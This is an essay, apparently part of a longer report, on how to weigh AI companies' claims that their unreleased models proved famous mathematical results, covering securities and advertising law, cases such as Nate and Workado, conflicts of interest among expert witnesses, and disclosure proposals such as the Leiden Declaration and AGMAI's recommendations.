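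The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough that it can include publicity that stirs up interest in a company, even if the publicity doesn't mention the shares. In August 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's share sale. Google added the text to its prospectus and warned that if the interview had broken the rules, buyers might have a year to demand their money back.

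If Alpöge had posted his letter on Tuesday 17 November, Anthropic would have faced the same difficulty. It might have had to add the letter to its prospectus, perhaps delaying the sale. Investors who paid $83 a share and then saw the price fall to $76 would have had good reason to ask for refunds.

For 25 days after an offering like this one, dealers must still give buyers a prospectus, and companies usually limit their publicity until that period ends. Alpöge's release came well within the 25 days, and a cautious lawyer would probably have preferred to wait until mid-December.

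Under the SEC's Rule 169, a company going public may keep releasing factual information of a kind it regularly publishes, as long as the information is meant for customers and others rather than investors and doesn't mention the offering. A company that announces a mathematical result every month could argue that another one was routine, but this would be harder to argue for a solution to the most famous open problem in mathematics.

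An employee's post counts as the company's if the company authorised it or helped prepare it. Alpöge published the letter on his own site, but he had asked his chief executive, Amodei, about making an announcement. If Amodei gave permission, the letter would be closer to a company statement.

### Misleading investors

The ban on misleading investors applies at all times, and it covers companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact, and statements that mislead because they leave something out, in connection with buying or selling securities. To violate the rule, a person must have known that the statement was misleading or have been reckless about whether it was.

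A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to trade. Suppose a company claims on its blog that its model proved a theorem without human help, when a team of mathematicians had supplied the main idea. The claim is false, and the company must have known that. It doesn't have to be addressed to shareholders, because investors also read company blogs.

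The company's best defence might be that nobody traded on the announcement. What happened to Anthropic's shares after the strongest mathematical result any AI company could have announced would support that defence. Investors suing for damages would also have to show that the deception had cost them money. Their case would be stronger if the company had told them the result proved its model could replace paid researchers, since that affects future revenue.

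Selective announcements are harder to challenge. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A company that announces ten solved problems without mentioning its failures has probably not broken the rule, but it probably has if it also says that its model solves "most" of the problems it tries when the true figure is 9%.

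Withholding good news about the proof would not have hurt investors who bought Anthropic's shares without knowing about it. If the news made the shares more valuable, those investors got more than they paid for. But employees who knew about the proof and bought shares before it was public could have broken the law against trading on material inside information.

### Advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers rather than investors. It can act against deceptive advertising even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. Its substantiation policy requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, including claims that a reasonable customer would infer from the advertisement.

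Alpöge used a version of Claude that customers couldn't buy. Praising Claude doesn't by itself make his letter an advertisement. But if Anthropic advertised subscriptions by saying that Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, many customers would assume they were getting that version, or one about as good. Anthropic would then need evidence that this assumption was true, as well as evidence for the proof.

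Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how the agency applies the law to testimonials, someone who endorses a product must disclose a connection to the seller if the audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Since 2023, the guides have expressly mentioned free products and early access as possible connections, even when the company asks for nothing in return. Computing credits or a preview of an unreleased model could therefore count.

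The guides also apply to employees who promote their employer's products online. Nearly every news report about the proof mentioned Alpöge's job at Anthropic, so few readers could have been misled about it. An employee who praised the company's model on a mathematics forum under a nickname would be in a much worse position.

| Rule | Company's blog post | Employee's own post | Outside mathematician's praise |
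|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on publicity during an offering | Covered if it stirs up interest in the company, unless it is routine factual information | Covered if the company authorised it or helped | Covered if the company paid for it, helped prepare it or distributed it |
| Ban on misleading investors | Covered if it contains a material falsehood or half-truth | Covered; the employee may be liable, and so may the company | An honest opinion is safe; a knowing lie about a material fact may not be |
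| Advertising law | Covered if it promotes a product | Covered if it promotes the employer's product; the job must be clear | Covered if the mathematician has a tie to the company, or the company uses the praise to sell |

Under Section 17(b) of the Securities Act, anyone a company pays to publicise its shares must disclose the payment. This rule wouldn't normally apply to a mathematician paid to call a proof beautiful, because the mathematician isn't describing the shares, but the FTC's guides might apply.

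### Nate

US prosecutors have brought one case that closely resembles the crudest suspicion, that people are doing the work a company credits to its AI. In April 2025 the US Attorney's office in Manhattan announced charges of securities fraud and wire fraud against Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the start-up Nate. The SEC also sued him. The indictment is an accusation, and the details here come from the prosecutors.

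Nate offered a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any retailer's website. Saniger told investors that AI did this without human intervention, except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. According to the prosecutors, the true rate of automation was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists, but the system could never complete purchases reliably.

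The prosecutors say Saniger hid this from investors and most employees, and restricted access to the internal figures on automation. But in 2022 The Information reported that people had handled most of the app's purchases during 2021. The company ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, leaving investors with almost total losses. The charges came more than two years later.

Nate had to repeat the alleged deception with every order, which took hundreds of workers and left records of what each of them did. A staged proof would have to be done only once, by a handful of people. The case shows that a founder may be willing to present human work as AI, and that a large workforce is hard to keep secret. We can't infer from it how often a small group of well-paid mathematicians would be caught.

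The Nate case also shows that the legal risk lies in claims about what a company sells. Nate was selling automation, so any investor would have considered its automation rate important. A proof of a famous conjecture is much further from what most AI companies sell.

### Workado

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In its case against the company, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general text, about the same as tossing a coin. Workado had also said that it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

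The FTC announced a proposed settlement in April 2025 and made the order final that August. Workado may not make claims about the accuracy of such products without reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The FTC had to prove only that Workado lacked support for its figure, not that anyone there had meant to deceive.

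This deception could be discovered because the tool was on sale. Anyone could test it on a few hundred texts of known origin and count the mistakes. If it were 98% accurate, it would get about 2 of every 100 texts wrong, and 47 mistakes per 100 would be far too many to blame on chance.

The same method works for an AI company's public models, but not for an internal one. Even a regulator with the power to demand documents would first need a reason to ask for them. In Nate's case, journalists had published such a reason long before the charges. For a single proof from an unreleased model, it would probably have to come from someone who saw the work being done.

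## How much weight an affiliation or payment should carry

Anyone who watched an unreleased model produce a proof probably works for the company that owns it. Lijie Chen, who ran OpenAI's model on the unit distance problem, knows more about that run than any outsider but has more reason to describe it favourably. Dismissing everyone with ties to the company would exclude the best witnesses, but ignoring those ties would mean accepting the company's word about itself. It is better to ask how much the person gains from a particular answer and whether anyone else can repeat what they did.

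### Grading the tie

How strong a tie is depends on how much someone's income or standing changes with whether the model succeeds. If an employee holds $5 million in shares and an announcement raises their price by 1%, the employee gains $50,000. A contractor who writes problems for $75 an hour earns the same whether or not the model later solves them.

| Tie | Possible gain from a favourable answer | Example |
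|---|---|---|
| Shares or employment | A higher share price, promotion, an employer's goodwill | Levent Alpöge at Anthropic |
| Payment that depends on the outcome | The payment itself | FrontierMath's problem writers, who earned $7,500 when the model failed |
| Fixed fee | Further work | Mercor's contractors |
| Computing credits | More credits | The Mathathon's teams |
| Early access | Continued access and a head start on other researchers | Epoch AI, which tested GPT-5.4 before release |
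| Solicited comment | Publicity, and a better chance of being asked again | The unit distance companion paper |
| Later employment | The job, if the person was already hoping for it | Ernest Ryu |

The table lists ties roughly from strongest to weakest, but the amounts can change the order. A team with $20,000 in credits probably has a stronger tie than someone who once earned $300 for a problem. A fixed fee also matters more when the company decides whom to hire again, since a referee who hopes for ten more assignments has a reason to please the company.

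An incentive's direction matters as much as its size. FrontierMath's problem writers lost money when the model solved their problems, so their praise for the model deserved more weight than an employee's would have.

### Which step the person controlled

Someone chose the problem behind a showcase result, a person or a model solved it, someone checked the proof, and someone judged how important the result was. A person's affiliation or payment matters only for the steps that person controlled, and it matters less if outsiders can repeat those steps.

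Checking is the easiest step to repeat. If an Anthropic employee had been the first to compile the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that would have made little difference, because dozens of other people also compiled the proof.

Readers can't check a judgement of importance by repeating it, but they can look for judgements made before the affiliation or payment began. Alon and colleagues collect several for the unit distance problem. A 2005 book on discrete geometry called it possibly the best-known problem in the field. Erdős offered $300 for a solution in 1982 and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. Thomas Bloom included it in a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's approach to the experts in May could not have influenced any of these judgements.

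Outsiders can't repeat the solving step if the company keeps the model internal. They can't repeat the choice of problem either, although a full list of attempts would show how the company chose it. An employee's account of an unreleased model's run therefore deserves the most caution, because the employee has a strong tie to the company and nobody outside it can repeat the run. A referee's fee for checking a formal proof is reason for very little caution.

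### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to quantify how much weight an affiliation or payment should carry. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

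A reader might start with odds of 1 to 50, or a chance of about 2%, that people secretly wrote a proof that a company credits to its model. All the numbers here are illustrative.

A critic then points out that the company employs specialists in the relevant field. A company that had staged the proof would almost certainly have such people, a probability we can round to 100%. But a company whose model really found the proof would probably have them too, to choose problems and check answers. If that probability is 91%, employing specialists raises the odds that the proof was staged by a factor of 100/91, or about 1.1.

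Next, an outsider gets a publicly available model to solve the same problem independently. Suppose the chance of this is 60% if the company's model did the work, and 3% if the problem was beyond AI and people had to write the proof. The factor is 3/60, or 0.05. Altogether, the odds become

(1/50) × 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.0011,

or about 1 to 900. The specialists' jobs barely changed the odds, while the public model's success cut them to a twentieth.

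The result depends on the starting odds. A more suspicious reader who starts at 1 to 5 ends at about 1 to 90. It also depends on how independent the second solution was. After OpenAI's unit distance announcement, GPT-5.5 solved the problem with a small hint from someone who knew that the conjecture was false. If that success was only three times as likely with an honest announcement as with a staged one, the factor is 1/3 and the odds fall only to about 1 to 140.

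Some financial evidence would be much stronger than a job title. Suppose an auditor found a contract, dated a month before the model's run, for a proof of the one lemma nobody had been able to prove. If such a contract would turn up in 30% of staged cases and 0.3% of honest ones, finding it would multiply the odds of staging by 100, from the original 1:50 to 2:1.

The multiplication gives the wrong result if the reader counts the same evidence twice. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 50 partly because the company employs specialists shouldn't then multiply by 1.1. Similarly, if nine experts repeat a company's assurance that nobody helped the model, their statements count as one piece of testimony.

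The odds also apply only to secret human authorship. A public model's success is weak evidence of whether someone gave the company's model a hint, and no evidence of how many other problems the company tried.

### The nine authors of the companion paper

OpenAI e-mailed the result to the nine mathematicians who then wrote the companion paper on the unit distance proof. No public evidence shows that the company paid any of them, but there is no explicit statement that it didn't.

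Alon and colleagues list public research agencies, universities, charitable foundations and fellowships in their acknowledgements, but no AI company. Gowers, for example, discloses that the Astera Foundation supports his work on automatic theorem proving. These lists normally cover research grants, so a mathematician who was paid to spend a weekend checking might not mention the fee.

Scientific American says the nine wrote their comments without OpenAI's direct involvement and that Litt "is not involved with the company". Gizmodo describes all nine as uninvolved with it. These descriptions make a fee less likely, although neither article mentions asking about one. Each author could settle the matter by stating whether they were paid.

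A modest fee would change little anyway. The nine were mainly responsible for checking the proof, and any number theorist can repeat that check from the published version. They also judged the result's importance, where a fee could matter more, but older judgements agree with theirs. They did not choose the problem or run the model, so even an unpaid author's statement that the model had no help is weak evidence.

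Their clearest benefit was early access. Will Sawin received OpenAI's e-mail on a Friday night or Saturday morning and had decided by Monday to write his own paper improving the result. OpenAI mentioned that paper in its announcement. He had a head start on every number theorist who first read the proof on 20 May. A head start like that could make an expert reluctant to offend the company.

It doesn't seem to have silenced Sawin, who told Gizmodo that outsiders didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had used or how many problems it had tried. In the companion paper, Melanie Matchett Wood warns that the result doesn't show all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Victor Wang asks whether mathematicians who post their papers freely mean to give them to AI companies, which may profit from them.

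OpenAI also chose which comments to repeat. In its announcement, it quoted Gowers's phrase "a milestone in AI mathematics", Arul Shankar's view that models can have original, ingenious ideas, and Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new. OpenAI ended the last quotation just before Bloom adds that some people in the area may be disappointed with "how little this tells us". It linked to the full paper, but many people will have read only the announcement.

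In Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, Michael Harris objects that the nine authors said almost nothing about OpenAI's preparations to sell shares or the growing public backlash against AI. He thinks Wang came closest to addressing them. It is fair to say the nine missed an opportunity, but experts whom a company asks about a proof will naturally write about the proof. A company can therefore get favourable coverage from honest experts just by asking them a narrow question.

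### The advisory group

Gowers and Wood also belong to AGMAI, the group that advised OpenAI on how to release its results. AGMAI says that it operates independently of any AI company and that its nine members take no payment for the work. But it began after OpenAI approached some of its members about an external advisory board.

Wood told The Harvard Crimson that AGMAI's members had declined to serve on OpenAI's own board and organised independently (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026). She said they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to be able to advise any company. AGMAI says OpenAI agreed to this arrangement. The Institute for Advanced Study hosts the group.

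Some mathematicians suspected that OpenAI was still behind AGMAI. Martin Hairer, one of the group's nine members, replied the day after the announcement with *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). He writes that OpenAI had approached people in response to the declaration by 25 Fields medallists, but hadn't contacted every eventual member. Only the members take part in their conversations, and the Institute provides their technical, legal and communications support. The members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from what he calls "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

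Hairer concedes to the critics that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians, that companies can ignore their advice, and that it would be naive to expect the companies not to use the group for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the way companies publish if they refused to say how to do better. He also thought refusing would let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch luddites. And he had signed the declaration, which called for companies to address its concerns, so he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down a chance to talk to one.

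In a comment under Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the companies' problem was a lack of advice. He wrote that they could easily have hired mathematicians to help them if they had been at all interested in academic standards. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves. OpenAI does employ mathematicians, and its releases have still drawn complaints about missing citations, which supports Buzzi's doubt about advice. But employees can't easily criticise their company in public, whereas AGMAI publishes its advice.

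Some mathematicians, including one member of AGMAI, also described the process of forming the group as confusing, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge. InternetUA's headline shows how easily readers can misunderstand the group's role, since it says that OpenAI had brought in an independent group to evaluate AI results, when AGMAI had not agreed to check any theorem. OpenAI also began its post about the group with its model's latest successes, which is the sort of publicity Hairer had expected.

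Members have no salary or fee to lose, so they have only a weak tie to the companies. They may learn about unreleased results, and they would lose influence if companies stopped consulting them. The confidentiality requirements could also keep them from telling other mathematicians something relevant.

The best evidence of AGMAI's independence from OpenAI is that it gave advice the company wouldn't have wanted. On 29 September, AGMAI opened its recommendations by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. A group that OpenAI controlled would hardly have begun with that request, which Capucci (2026) singled out for praise on Mathstodon. AGMAI can be independent and still useful to OpenAI, because people who see the names of eminent advisers may trust results that those advisers never examined.

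### Whether funding shifts findings

Medicine has the best evidence that sponsors influence research. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that combines evidence from medical studies. They collected 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

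They reported that manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the treatment worked, with a 95% confidence interval, or range of plausible values, of 1.19 to 1.37. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would. Manufacturers' studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, meaning the authors' own interpretation of their results (1.19 to 1.51), and 0.83 times as likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their results (0.70 to 0.98).

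The manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding (hiding from patients or researchers who is getting which treatment), so poor technique doesn't explain the difference.

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials that a manufacturer had sponsored, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Manufacturers may choose to test more promising treatments, but that can't explain this result, because two rival drugs can't each be better than the other. The team pointed to choices that can favour one side, such as the doses, the patients admitted and the way the results are written up.

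This pattern doesn't carry over to the truth of a theorem. Readers can't easily rerun a drug trial, so they have to trust its results. A proof contains its own evidence, and a sponsor can't make an invalid step valid by choosing a convenient comparison. Once Lean has checked the Riemann proof, it would make no sense to multiply the odds that it is wrong by 1.27 because Anthropic employs its author.

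The pattern applies much better to claims about the model. A company can choose favourable problems, compare its model with a weak rival or with none, and leave out failures. It can also report a correct theorem and then exaggerate what the theorem shows about the product, which is closely parallel to the gap Lundh and colleagues found between results and conclusions.

Research on industry ties in AI has found clearer effects on the choice of topics than on the findings. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and aligning them with human intentions. They gave less attention to problems that appear in use, including bias. This doesn't show that any of the papers was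 wrong.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a neighbouring field. About half of the social media research in leading journals had ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and most of these ties were undisclosed. Papers with ties also tended to focus less on the effects of platform design.

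Mathematical capability claims don't seem to have an equivalent of Cochrane's risk ratio. The nearest evidence in AI is that the GPQA scores companies reported were generally close to Epoch AI's own results, but a company can report its score accurately and still have chosen a favourable benchmark.

### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, doesn't always protect people from bad advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and suggest a figure.

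Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. The estimators who knew discounted the advice by roughly $6 instead of $3, but that was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates averaged about $18, compared with about $17 for those who hadn't been told, and they earned less.

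Advisers in the experiment may have exaggerated because they felt free to do so after giving fair warning, or because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. Both explanations could apply to a mathematician who names an employer in the first line and then praises its model without restraint. The experiment is less relevant to a proof, which readers can check for themselves, than to an employee's account of how much the model did alone.

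Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), people trusted advisers less after learning of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow their advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Both conditions apply to a reader who learns of a mathematician's employer from a news article, so that reader should feel less pressure.

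Readers may also discount a result too much because of who funded it. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying the funding source and the quality of the methods. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. The discount was as large for rigorous trials as for weaker ones.

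Other readers hardly react to disclosures. In a randomised trial at a medical journal (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), reviewers who received the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures with the manuscript gave almost the same ratings as reviewers who didn't.

Disclosure can discourage people from taking on a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Mathematicians might likewise turn down a fee from an AI company if they knew it would appear beside their names. Disclosure helps less when the conflict is unavoidable, as it is for an employee describing their employer's internal model.

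### Judging a claim by its source

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy, and a defender of the AI companies could say that this whole method commits it. The objection is right for theorems. A proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's honesty, so anyone who doubts a proof should look for a mistake in it.

But a capability claim also depends on testimony. When an employee says that nobody gave the model a hint, the reader has no argument to inspect, only the employee's word. Courts, historians and ordinary people all consider what a witness stands to gain. Doing so isn't a fallacy, as long as the reader treats the employee's tie to the company as a reason to look for better evidence and not as proof of a lie.

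An affiliation or payment matters much less once better evidence exists. Chen's employer, for example, would matter much less if OpenAI released complete logs that an auditor could authenticate. The same should be true of prestige. A reader who accepts that a model worked alone because Gowers, a Fields medallist, repeated the claim is also judging it by its source, and Gowers had only been told about the run.

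### When nearly every expert has a tie

The companies' mathematical programmes now reach so many people that an expert with no ties may be hard to find. OpenAI is offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that top mathematicians met at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in early August 2026 to discuss what would be left for people to do.

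OpenAI's pledge to the Simons Foundation was part of a $15 million effort that Anthropic also backs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Torres (2026) notes in *No. 031* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that the companies are helping to pay for the standards meant to govern their own tools.

Such ties will probably become more common. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommend sustained partnerships, guided by the mathematical community, between universities, companies and public agencies.

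If everyone has a tie, however, a reader learns almost nothing from the fact that an expert has one. A free ChatGPT account is about as common among honest experts as among biased ones, so its factor in the odds calculation is close to 1. The reader has to consider the tie's size and direction instead. Someone with a free account has much less at stake than someone with $5 million in shares.

A source with opposing ties can be more useful than one with no ties, as when Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos could also solve the unit distance problem. But the rivalry is only a limited check, because both companies benefit when the public believes that AI can do research mathematics. Mathematicians who depend on people valuing human proofs have an interest in the opposite conclusion, and readers should allow for that too.

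It is also still possible to find experts without significant ties for a particular job, as First Proof's organisers did for their second round.

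## What mathematicians and journals ask companies to disclose

Readers can take a mathematician's tie to an AI company into account only if they know about it. Many journals make authors declare such ties, but AI companies usually announce their mathematical results on their own websites, where no editor can require disclosure.

### What journals require

Medical journals have the strictest common standard. Those that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ask authors to fill in a form disclosing all support for the work itself, whenever it was given, and most other relevant ties from the past 36 months, such as grants, consulting fees, shares, paid travel and seats on advisory boards. Authors must also list free equipment and services, which would presumably include computing credits. The form mainly covers the past, so Ernest Ryu could have completed it honestly in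 October 2025 without mentioning his later job at OpenAI, as long as he wasn't already discussing the job.

Mathematicians have no common disclosure form. Commercial publishers such as Springer Nature and Elsevier ask for competing-interest statements in their mathematics journals too, but university and society journals have traditionally expected little beyond a list of grants. Most mathematicians first post their papers on the preprint server arXiv, which has no conflict-of-interest form. arXiv expects authors to report significant use of generative AI, in line with the customs of their subject, and doesn't accept an AI tool as an author.

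The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many large publishers follow, said in 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper or declare whether they have a conflict of interest. If a company could list its model as the sole author, no author could declare who had paid for the work.

The American Mathematical Society's *Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community* describes an ad hoc group that the society has set up, whose topics include AI in publications. An older part of the society's ethical guidelines is already relevant to the companies' behaviour. It asks mathematicians who announce a result to publish full details without unreasonable delay, because a premature claim discourages others working on the same problem. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems, and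 it published the details 15 days later. That is a short wait in mathematics, but during that time many people working on an open problem couldn't know whether OpenAI had already solved it.

*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers disclose any use of AI that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement. The test is whether a reader or reviewer in the same field would reasonably need to know about it. The draft divides research into 18 tasks, including literature search, data cleaning and translation, but not proving a theorem. A mathematician whose model had found an entire proof would probably have to report it as "idea generation" or "hypothesis development".

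### What the rules miss

The draft standard covers only peer-reviewed articles, and existing journal rules don't bind a company that publishes a proof on its own site. OpenAI put its 722 October papers in its own repository, and Levent Alpöge posted the Riemann proof on his personal website. An editor could demand declarations if either later submitted the work to a journal, but most people would have formed their opinion of the model by then. Securities and advertising law still apply to companies, but they mainly forbid misleading claims and don't require a full account of how a model found a proof.

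Journal rules on AI are also designed to stop academics from hiding a model's help, which they may do to get more credit for a proof. A company that sells the model, such as OpenAI, gains by hiding human help and would willingly disclose that it used AI. A useful form would require companies to state which people contributed mathematical ideas, who paid them, and how many similar problems the model had failed to solve.

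### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of 16 people then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which they published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's worldwide body, has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed.

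The group asks mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers, covering language models, proof assistants and other software. The human authors remain responsible for the proof and its citations. If they can't properly trace the sources of a result, they should say so in the paper. With such a warning in OpenAI's August paper on sphere packing, readers would at least have known that the model might be reusing someone else's argument, which was Stephen Miller's complaint.

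The group also objects to companies announcing results by press release or blog post, often without a paper. It argues that these announcements exaggerate the role of the tools, undervalue the earlier human work that made them possible, and treat success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who led the project, cited Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example. The company announced in 2024 that the model had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

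The group proposes insisting on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases in a supporting role. This would give mathematicians time to judge a result's importance and trace its sources, but it wouldn't do much to test a capability claim. Referees read the proof and don't normally ask for the model's logs, so a proof secretly written by people could pass peer review as easily as it could pass a computer check.

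The Leiden Declaration asks that collaborations with companies meet, at a minimum, the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and that employees and contributors remain free to speak openly about a company's policies and priorities. It also calls on mathematical organisations to help researchers get legal representation, because companies have the stronger bargaining position. The original arrangement for FrontierMath would fit badly with these principles, since contributors who don't know that OpenAI is the sponsor can hardly speak openly about its priorities.

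The group says very little about payments. One passage sympathetically acknowledges that companies have offered "lucrative jobs, monetary rewards, computing resources" and interesting work at a time when universities are short of money and academic jobs are insecure, but it doesn't ask anyone to declare what they received. A mathematician could complete the recommended tool section in full, naming the model and the hours of computing, without mentioning that they own shares in the company that built the model. The group may have assumed that journals already deal with financial interests, but only some mathematics journals do.

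Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the group, thinks its most important demand is that AI companies follow the same principles. But the group has no means of enforcing this, and it acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in the companies' decisions.

### The advisory group's recommendations

AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, published more detailed recommendations on 29 September. It reports that "a clear plurality" of respondents to its survey supported them, meaning the largest group but not necessarily a majority.

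AGMAI's recommendations depend on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI asks only for the usual steps: a preprint, submission to a journal and talks. If nobody understands it yet, AGMAI gives the company a list of five items to follow.

The first is about the quality of the papers. Before release, the company should search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever introduced them, even if its model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a clear introduction and precise statements. AGMAI accepts that models may not reach a mathematician's standard but says the company must still do its best.

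Next, AGMAI asks companies to deposit their results promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of later changes. That record also helps outsiders judge the model. OpenAI repaired 14 of its October proofs within four days, and a reader who sees only the repaired versions will overestimate how reliable the model was. The same item asks companies not to treat such releases as "marketing vehicles", because this burdens the mathematical community.

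The third item would be the most useful for someone investigating whether a result was staged. For every result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, the chain of thought or a summary of it, the time taken and the estimated cost. AGMAI also strongly encourages companies to release the model's first, unedited output, which could reveal gaps that people later filled.

AGMAI also wants companies to formalise proofs as far as possible and to say clearly how much they have formalised. Each formal proof should come with a challenge file containing the statement to be proved, so that a program called comparator can check that the proof matches it. Someone still has to check that this statement is the paper's main theorem. In OpenAI's October release, it wasn't in about 38 cases.

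Finally, a company should explain how it came to use AI on each problem it solved. If it releases many results together, it should also explain how it chose the problems and state how many others of similar difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

This leaves a gap where selection matters most, because a company that announces one spectacular proof has to explain how it came to use AI on that problem but doesn't have to report its failures on others. A company can also avoid the whole list by having a staff mathematician learn the proof thoroughly before publication. The result then counts as one that a person understands, so AGMAI doesn't ask for prompts, costs or failures.

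Even a company that reports its failures may leave some out, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Medicine has a partial solution. Since 2005, journals that follow the medical editors' committee have required researchers to register a clinical trial before the first patient enrols, so a trial that fails still leaves a public trace. An AI company could similarly deposit an encrypted list of problems with AGMAI before a run and publish the key afterwards. First Proof's organisers kept their solutions secret the same way. Registration would work only if outsiders could also tell that the company hadn't tried unregistered problems.

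A company could also follow all five items and still have staged its result. None of them covers whom the company paid, which of its employees contributed ideas, or what training data it used, so following them would not reveal that the company had bought a lemma.

AGMAI adds that companies should pay for the work of understanding their results, with existing nonprofits deciding where the money goes. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) gives grants and conferences as examples. OpenAI's $5 million pledge to the Simons Foundation in October roughly fits this recommendation if the foundation decides how to spend the money. OpenAI also said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes itself, which fits less well if the company chooses the topics.

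### The request to stop

AGMAI's first request was that companies stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use. OpenAI didn't follow it, and replied in its October announcement that evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for those fields faster.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for testing, since a developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it. But it could do much of that testing on problems that mathematicians have solved and not yet published, as First Proof does. It doesn't need to work through 4,000 open problems and publish hundreds of answers.

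A company can ignore AGMAI's request and still get its publicity. If it solves an important problem, AGMAI wants the result published as soon as possible, because other mathematicians would otherwise waste time on it. Capucci highlights a different solution, in which companies give all mathematicians equitable access to their frontier models. Outsiders could then rerun the proofs and would depend much less on what the company chose to disclose. OpenAI's free ChatGPT accounts for scientists don't provide this access, because the most striking results have come from models that aren't available on ChatGPT. OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the October papers.

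### Opponents and supporters

Many mathematicians object to more than a lack of disclosure. The declaration by 25 Fields medallists appeared on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The medallists argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that mass-producing "true/false" answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods and cite earlier work. They don't list anything that companies should disclose, and they don't mention payments to mathematicians.

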